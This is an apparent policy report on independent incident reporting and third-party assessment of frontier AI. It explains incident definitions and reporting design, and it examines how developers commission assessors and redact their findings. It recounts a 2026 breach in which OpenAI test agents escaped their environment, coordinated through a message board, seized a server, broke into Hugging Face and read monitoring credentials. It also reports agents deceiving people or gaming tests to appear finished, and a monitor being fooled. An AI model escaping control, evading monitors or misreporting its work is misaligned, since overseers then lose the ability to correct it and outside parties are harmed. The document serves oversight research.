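# Independent incident reporting for frontier AI safety failures

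## What an incident report is and what makes a reporting channel independent

An incident report is a person's or company's account of something that went wrong, or nearly did, sent to a body that can learn from it or act on it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have used such reports for decades, but frontier AI has little comparable reporting. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them. An agent is a model with access to software tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that let it carry out tasks on its own. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer.

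When an agent does something dangerous, the developer usually holds the activity logs, the model and the training records, and decides whether anyone else hears about the event. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on public information, so they usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter its users. Anyone could see the flattery, but the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several training changes, each harmless when judged alone, had combined badly. Outsiders could not test that explanation using screenshots.

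Cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build products on a model may see signs of trouble that the developer misses, and some harms show up only in the lives of the people they affect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting channel is a standing route by which a company or person tells a named recipient about an incident, near miss or hazard. For frontier AI, it has to gather both the evidence the developer holds and the evidence the developer missed.

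### From hazard to harm

Suppose a developer builds an agent to manage companies' data storage. Before release, the developer red-teams it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. The testers notice that the agent sometimes deletes live files when asked to free up space. This is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The developer releases the agent anyway, and a medical wholesaler connects it to the disk that holds its delivery orders. Nothing has happened yet, but the fault can now do damage. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call this stage a situation.

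On 1 March the agent tries to delete the orders and fails only because a technician has locked the disk for an unrelated repair. This is a near miss, an event that could reasonably have become an incident but did not. On 1 April the agent tries again when the disk is not locked. The wholesaler loses its orders, and pharmacies go without insulin for two days.

That last event is an incident, an event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set to prevent harm. If the wholesaler had barred the agent from the disk and the agent had opened it but changed nothing, that would also have been an incident, because the agent would have crossed a limit. The failed deletion of 1 March is a precursor, an earlier event that showed the same weakness as a later incident.

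Definitions of "incident" vary widely. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and call hazards and situations "issues", because the two categories are detected differently. Only testing and similar checks can reveal an issue before anything goes wrong, whereas an incident becomes visible once the system is in use, often to different people. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts events of "harm or near harm", so it would include the failed deletion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "incident" for actual harm and would classify the same event as a hazard, if at all. Individual laws use even narrower definitions.

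Leaving out near misses could discard most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow a similar pattern, partly because, as Sidhu and colleagues found, AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses.

### Control incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies gave the name "control incident" to the kind of event that most concerns frontier developers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It calls advanced AI systems "super intelligence", or SI. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise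 the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or ensures human oversight. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal had hidden a delete command in an email that the storage agent read (known as prompt injection), the agencies would not treat the resulting action as the primary cause of a control incident. A control near-miss is an event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

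The main definition is open to argument because the action must be "significant" and the limits may be "implicit". Most people would say the wholesaler implicitly forbade deleting live orders when it asked for more disk space, but the developer may have to make that judgement about its own product. The NSA (2026) added to the confusion with a press release that describes control incidents as significant actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that worked from the press release could leave out an event confined to its own test machines, even though the guidance covers such events.

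In a control incident the AI system is the source, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves physical machinery it should have left alone, may cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident. The workshop slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management* divide the agency's work similarly, with one workstream for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction.

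The distinction affects who has a reason to report an incident. The victim of a break-in at least has a reason to report it, because they want help. After a control incident, the company with the best evidence is often the one whose system did the damage, and the injured party may not know that an AI agent was involved.

### The four jobs of a reporting system

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that incident reporting can limit further harm and expose weak controls, though it does not prevent hazards from arising. For reporting to do this, somebody has to collect reports, investigate the serious ones, recommend changes, and check that the developer made them. A body may do one of these jobs without the others.

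Most existing AI incident-reporting efforts collect reports rather than investigate incidents. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists reporting forms run by several organisations, including the AI Incident Database, which gathers incidents reported in the news. By September 2023 that database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). Its editors can classify a press article about the insulin shortage, but they have no power to demand the storage agent's logs.

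Other industries often split the work on purpose. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of spills and rail accidents and passes them to the agency concerned. NASA collects confidential reports from aviation workers, though it does not regulate airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority to make anyone act on its findings. Dixon and Frase want a similar independent board for AI, which would find root causes and recommend safety measures but leave the fourth job to another body.

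Checking that a recommendation was carried out is the easiest job to neglect, because publishing the recommendation can seem like the end of the process. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a useful partial test. One of its criteria for incident reporting is whether officials have published records of receiving, handling or reporting specific AI incidents since 2024. A working channel produces such records, but a record that an incident was handled is weaker evidence of a fix than a retest of the repaired system.

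### What independence consists of

Many outside examinations of frontier models are commissioned assessments, which take place at the developer's invitation and on terms agreed with it, whether or not it pays. In an independent investigation, the organisation being investigated does not control the scope, access, staff or publication. Plenty of arrangements fall between the two, so it helps to break independence into smaller questions.

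- Who chooses the investigator? A developer that picks its own can pass over anyone likely to be harsh.
- Who pays? Money matters most when the payer can withhold the next contract. A compulsory levy on the whole industry gives a single developer much less leverage.
- Who sets the scope and the access to logs, models and staff? An honest investigator who sees a tenth of the logs can vouch for a tenth of the logs.
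- Who can edit the findings? Cutting a trade secret or a dangerous technical detail is often reasonable, but the same power can remove an embarrassment.
- Who decides whether and when to publish?
- Who can punish, and whom? A regulator's power to fine may force a company to cooperate and frighten its employees into silence.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, with employee-level access and a right to publish. The proposal deals well with access and publication but, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) objects, it would be voluntary and rest on contract, not law. By contrast, the European Union's scientific panel on general-purpose AI has a legal basis but no independent power to compel access or require action on its findings.

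A reporting channel must be independent even before any investigation begins. Dixon and Frase count only reports to an outside body as incident reports, which excludes entries in a company's bug tracker and complaints from its customers to the company. An outside recipient is necessary but not enough. If only the developer can send reports, even an honest recipient learns only what the developer chooses to send. The wholesaler, the technician and the red-team testers each knew part of what happened with the storage agent, and an independent channel would accept a report from any of them.

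### Names, duties and delays

In a confidential system a few trusted people know who made the report, while in an anonymous one only the reporter knows. Anonymity makes it harder to investigate a report because nobody can contact the reporter with follow-up questions. Confidential systems often rely on de-identification, which means removing whatever would reveal who made a report or whom it concerns before others read it. This is likely to be hard for frontier AI because there are so few developers that a description of the model may be enough to identify the company.

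Hiding a reporter's name does not always remove the fear of reprisal, and some systems add a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who report in good faith from specified penalties or lawsuits. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from discovery in court.

Whether reporting is mandatory is separate from who knows the reporter's name. In a mandatory system, the law requires reports and may penalise failure to report. These duties usually cover severe harm, while voluntary channels collect reports of near misses and hazards below that threshold. The wording of a duty can affect how many incidents are reported. Wei and Heim describe research finding that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average in US states that required companies to report data breaches to the state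 attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Delay also has two parts. Detection lag is the time between an event and its discovery by the responsible organisation, and notification lag is the time between discovery and telling those affected or an authority. Suppose the storage agent's developer finds the failed deletion of 1 March in its logs on 20 May and tells the wholesaler on 3 June. The detection lag is 80 days and the notification lag is 14 days. Because the orders vanished on 1 April, even notice on 20 May would have come too late. A legal deadline that starts at discovery limits only the notification lag, so a developer that rarely reads its logs can meet the deadline and still give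 notice long after the event.

### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and sorted the design choices into seven dimensions. The right-hand column shows how each dimension applies to the storage agent.

| Dimension | Options | The storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Teach other developers about the fault, or penalise the one that released it |
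| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The wholesaler tells the developer, or a tester tells an agency |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety; also security if an attacker planted the command |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Report the red-team result, or wait for the lost orders |
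| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | The law may require a report of the shortage and leave the failed deletion to goodwill |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | The technician's name goes to everyone, to a few people or to nobody |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warn other customers, publish, inspect the developer or fine it |

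A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people hold back when a candid report can bring a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) uses the example of cybersecurity to argue that governments should first settle which decisions a report is meant to drive, since those determine its deadline and contents. Healey believes US federal agencies skipped that step and ended up with 13 separate forms for cyber incidents. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form.

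Independence depends on who receives the reports and who carries out the audit, but it is not one of the seven dimensions, so the questions about choosing, paying and editing have to accompany the table. Proposals for AI reporting have often left even the basic choices open. Of 30 articles that Wei and Heim examined, only three addressed all seven dimensions, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, and 14 did not cover what would happen after a report arrived.

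## Red-team findings that developers commission and publish

Since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, and other frontier developers have made similar arrangements. The testers often find faults, and the developers often publish them. But the developers commission these assessments, and they make or share several of the decisions that determine whether the public can read an adverse finding.

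### From the invitation to the published summary

The developer begins by choosing testers. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK government safety institutes on its o3 model, and with private groups including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. The choice of testers can leave flaws undetected even if none of them is lenient. For example, a developer that invites only experts on biological weapons is unlikely to learn that its storage agent deletes live files.

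The two sides then agree on scope and access. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods to a particular danger. A group that reviews a company's safety argument, instead of testing a model, needs internal documents and access to employees. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal materials, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can ask for more, but only if it knows what to ask for, so it will miss a troubling log that no employee mentions.

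Short testing periods can also limit what red teams find. METR had less time to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini than it had for earlier OpenAI models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and it warned that more effort would probably have drawn out stronger performance. When a published test reports no problems, readers can be unable to tell whether it was rushed or thorough.

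Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only then is too late. A developer may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it, and some of the worst losses of control could happen during that period. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot examine by questioning the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

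Confidentiality terms limit who may know what the tester has seen. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and which company built it, and they refer to it by codename. Developers would be unlikely to share such models without these precautions, but the precautions also mean that fewer people can notice when two companies' models show the same weakness and use a precursor at one company to warn the other.

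The last step is writing the public account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, "where possible and relevant". The developer decides what is relevant. Suppose a tester reports that the storage agent deleted live files in 12 of 40 trials, and the system card reads "external testers noted occasional errors in file management". That would be true, but a medical wholesaler would learn almost nothing from it.

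Reviewers can protect a finding by publishing their original review alongside any revised version. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic planned changes to its report, so METR wrote an updated review, but it published both versions and told readers to prefer the original. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

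### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. The four developers let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see non-public information about how the companies used and monitored agents. METR published the resulting Frontier Risk Report in May. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements for this access.

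The report's main subject was the "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the report as concluding that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

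To assess agents' motives, METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment, in which a model pursued something other than what its developer or user intended. It rated them by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its bounds and how much it had done to avoid detection. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

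Some of the incidents came from METR's own tests. Others came from system cards and private reports by the companies, so METR could count them only if the companies had detected and disclosed them. The 44 cases are good evidence that such behaviour occurs at several developers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, and a developer that looks harder for trouble may contribute more of them. The absence of power-seeking cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because an agent that hid its actions well would be missing from the collection.

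The companies had more direct control over what the public saw. According to METR's announcement, as reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version. This is less damaging than control over the conclusions, because METR could weigh the private evidence before deciding what it believed. But an outside expert who doubted METR's judgement could check it only against the evidence the companies had approved.

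Some published findings are unflattering to the developer. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. But METR noted that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought the models of the time would find it very difficult to do the same, because they needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks.

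### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report, its own argument about how dangerous its models are. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), it divided its argument about misalignment into eight claims. It argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain the harm from milder misalignment.

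Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

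The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. Confidence in a company's monitoring could carry over, at least partly, to its next model, but confidence that a model is too weak to do great harm does not apply to a stronger one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions would therefore have left a careful reader of the public report too confident in that monitoring, even if every published sentence was accurate.

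Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments, though it made small changes to wording and method. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the public knows about it only because METR published a statement of the terms. Nobody can measure how much an unused veto affects what a reviewer chooses to write.

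Two weeks later, Anthropic used its editing rights on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and METR had far greater access for it than for the misalignment review. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had taken place, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

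In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but disagreed with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. Anthropic left this disagreement in the public version but redacted much of what an outsider would need to decide who was right. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

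### Assessors inside the building

Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to host embedded assessors, a version of the inside evaluators that Amodei proposed. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR researchers receive Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and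 details of model architecture. It had a broader right over METR's November study, from which it could remove "any non-public information". Other outside evaluators at Anthropic get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed on a scope with each. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own oversight during training, testing and internal use.

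| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | On site, within a scope agreed for each group |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information |
| Publication and delay | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, and OpenAI may request a delay |
| Comment on the limits | METR may describe a redaction and say whether it was justified | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

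"Confidential information" covers much more than a fixed list would, since almost everything inside a frontier developer is confidential. A delay can also do more harm than a redaction. A short delay gives the developer time to fix a fault before criminals learn of it, but if customers are running the faulty agent and nobody warns them, they remain at risk until the delay ends.

In December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The restrictions might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If Apollo had lacked the right to discuss these limits, readers could have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

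OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's 12 September pledge, but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to accept them. OpenAI's protocols also cover conversations with employees. This is a sensitive subject because the company fired three safety researchers in October, in a dispute that one researcher said concerned communications with METR.

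SE Gyges (2026) is a harsher critic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even Anthropic's version cannot work. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station in large banks, but Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

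Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports answers part of the complaint, but not the point about authority, because a developer, unlike a bank, can dismiss its examiner. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, so money is a smaller problem here than in ordinary auditing. METR does accept model access and tokens, the credits that pay for running a model. Because its work consists of examining frontier models, losing access could hurt it more than losing a fee.

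### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

No experiment has tested how the choice of assessor affects findings about frontier AI, but a large one has tested this for factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

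*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants, while the other half kept the old system. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate technical team remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of plants, so auditors knew that someone might check their figures. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

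Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives, more than competence or character, produced the false readings.

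Emissions in the reformed group then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. The dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate figures, made the largest cuts.

Letting a client choose and pay its examiner can corrupt findings on a large scale, even when the law requires the examination, and this is the Gujarat finding that applies best to AI. The size of the effect does not apply, because Gujarat's auditors competed for fees in a crowded, low-priced market, whereas METR takes no fee and has published several criticisms of the companies that give it access. The experiment also changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much any one change would achieve alone.

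Some of the remedy would be hard to copy for AI. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, and few groups can assess a frontier model competently. A second team in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed instrument or limit for misalignment. Repeat checks may still be easier for AI because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model and its logs, while a second team can't measure smoke that has already dispersed. The reduction in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst offenders, so honest reporting about AI might have less effect if nobody with authority receives it.

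### What a clean report is worth

An example with invented figures illustrates how filtering affects a reader who sees only published results. Suppose that one frontier model in five has a certain serious flaw, that testing finds the flaw 60% of the time when present, and that testing never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that developers suppress half of the adverse findings and that those reports appear clean to the public.

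| Out of 1,000 models | Every finding published | Half of adverse findings suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw found and reported | 120 | 60 |
| Flaw found, but report appears clean | 0 | 60 |
| Flaw missed, report clean | 80 | 80 |
| No flaw, report clean | 800 | 800 |
| Clean reports that hide a flaw | 80 of 880, or 9.1% | 140 of 940, or 14.9% |

If developers publish every red-team finding, a clean report lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 9%. If they withhold half of their adverse findings, the same report lowers it only to about 15%, less than half the reduction. If they withhold all of them, the estimate stays at 20%.

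Better testing cannot make up for suppressed findings. If testers found every flaw but developers still suppressed half of the findings, 100 of the 200 flawed models would still get clean reports. The chance that a model with a clean report was flawed would be 100 in 900, or about 11%. The public would learn less from these tests than from mediocre ones whose findings were all published.

In general, if *p* is the share of models with the flaw, *d* the chance that testing finds it and *s* the share of adverse findings that developers suppress, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

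$$\frac{p\,[1-d(1-s)]}{1-p\,d(1-s)}$$

The chance that the public hears about an existing flaw is *d*(1 − *s*). A reader can sometimes estimate *d* from a description of the tests, but usually cannot estimate *s*.

### How much filtering there is

Half is probably too pessimistic for some developers, which do publish findings that embarrass them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. The August report disclosed training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth case in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic found the case while gathering transcripts to share with METR, which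 suggests that outside scrutiny can bring a fault to light even before the outsider has read anything.

If developers suppressed only one adverse finding in ten, a clean report in the example would leave a 10% chance of a flaw, close to the figure if they published everything. But we can't infer the suppression rate from the embarrassing findings that developers do publish, because nobody can count the ones that never appeared. A company that has been candid in the past might still suppress a finding that threatened a major release. The Gujarat auditors, for example, were least reliable when accurate reports would have harmed their clients.

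Some redactions also protect the public. A full account of how someone defeated a monitor could help the next attacker, and publishing training methods could speed up a race that safety researchers would like to slow down. Developers therefore have good reason to withhold these details from the public, but less reason to withhold them from every independent person. A second cleared reviewer could read the full version and confirm that the redactions had not changed its meaning.

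An assessor's right to announce redactions also helps, and the same example shows how much. Suppose the 60 suppressed findings stay secret, but each report now carries a notice that the developer removed something important, and developers also redact a tenth of the 880 clean reports for ordinary security reasons. The chance of a flaw is then 9% for a report without a notice, the same as under honest publication, and about 46% for a report with one. Readers still do not learn what the flaw is, but they know which reports to ask about.

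The most practical argument for commissioned work is that outsiders currently have little else. METR lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model without an invitation, but they cannot download a company's monitoring system or the logs of its internal agents. A tester that rejected every unsatisfactory condition would often get no access, and METR has won better terms by accepting poor ones first. But it still needed OpenAI's consent to investigate the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, even though the damage had already reached another company.

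## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Nobody had told the agents to do this, so the breach was a control incident.

Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July. OpenAI released its report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate analysis. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found OpenAI's account notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. But only OpenAI could describe what its staff had noticed beforehand.

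### Six weeks of warnings

By 12 May, agents in training had started leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at about that time, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company does not say whom the team told, but it says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

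A rule limited to actual harm would not have covered the May sighting, but one that included near misses and broken limits would have, because the agents had used an internet connection that OpenAI had denied them. The training team might still not have filed a report. Models often cheat on their tasks, and a busy team could easily have treated this as one more example. A clear trigger, such as any unapproved internet access by an agent in training or testing, would have left less to the team's judgement.

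The obvious recipient of a report was OpenAI's own response team, but Hugging Face also had reason to want one. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents, doing unrelated work, had written to Hugging Face's platform through accounts that did not belong to OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July breach and does not say whether its staff noticed it at the time. If staff had noticed and told Hugging Face that day, Hugging Face would have had 46 days' warning that OpenAI's agents were using its site without permission.

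On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders did not discover this for another eight days.

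A near-miss reporting rule could easily have failed here, even though people had looked at the right evidence. Even if the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA had already existed, staff who believed the run could safely continue might, for the same reason, have judged in good faith that the event was too minor to report. An outside recipient with similar reports from other developers might have judged the event differently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) notes that other developers' agents have also improvised message boards.

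Late on 4 July the server failed under the volume of agent activity. The next day responders found that agents had taken it over, and OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had exploited.

OpenAI did send one report outside the company before the breach, telling JFrog about the flaw in its software. Software makers routinely accept such reports, and OpenAI knew whom to tell and what to send. But JFrog could only repair its software. It had no responsibility for the other half of the discovery, that agents under test had taken control of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's technical report does not mention notifying a government about this, whatever the law required at the time.

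A near-miss rule was more likely to catch this precursor than any of the others, because the server had failed and responders had already opened a security incident. A report filed on 6 July would have given an outside body five days to understand it and persuade OpenAI to keep the tests off.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its repairs had closed the routes that responders knew about, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this second breakout also went undetected.

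A near-miss rule would not have caught the restart, because restarting was a decision rather than an event. A condition on resuming might have caught it. For example, OpenAI could have required someone outside the testing team to confirm that a new group of agents could not get out. The response leaders did not understand how the agents had been coordinating, so they had little reason to check whether new agents would do it again.

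The public learned about these warnings in stages. On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote, based on OpenAI's statements, that staff had not noticed the misbehaviour for weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some staff had seen part of it in late May, about three months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with the missed alerts, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

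### Nine days to find the source

The breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face ended it by cutting off the agents' access. The table counts days from the first intrusion, using the dates in the two August reports.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an AI agent | 5 |
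| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | 6 |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes a public statement | 10 |

OpenAI's detection lag was nine days, or eight if measured to the 19 July alert, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Its notification lag was less than a day, so it would have complied with a law that gave developers 24 hours from discovery to tell the victim. Measured from the 27 June alert, however, Hugging Face waited 23 days to hear about agents that OpenAI's staff had already seen misbehaving.

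Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did, and had locked the agents out a week before OpenAI knew they were its own. Hugging Face also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from a Modal customer's computing space. OpenAI's report gives no date on which OpenAI told that customer, or the user whose account the agents had used on another, unnamed service.

Luck played a part in the detection. The alert on 19 July came from agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect itself with the break-in it had read about three days earlier.

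Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had sent the alert.

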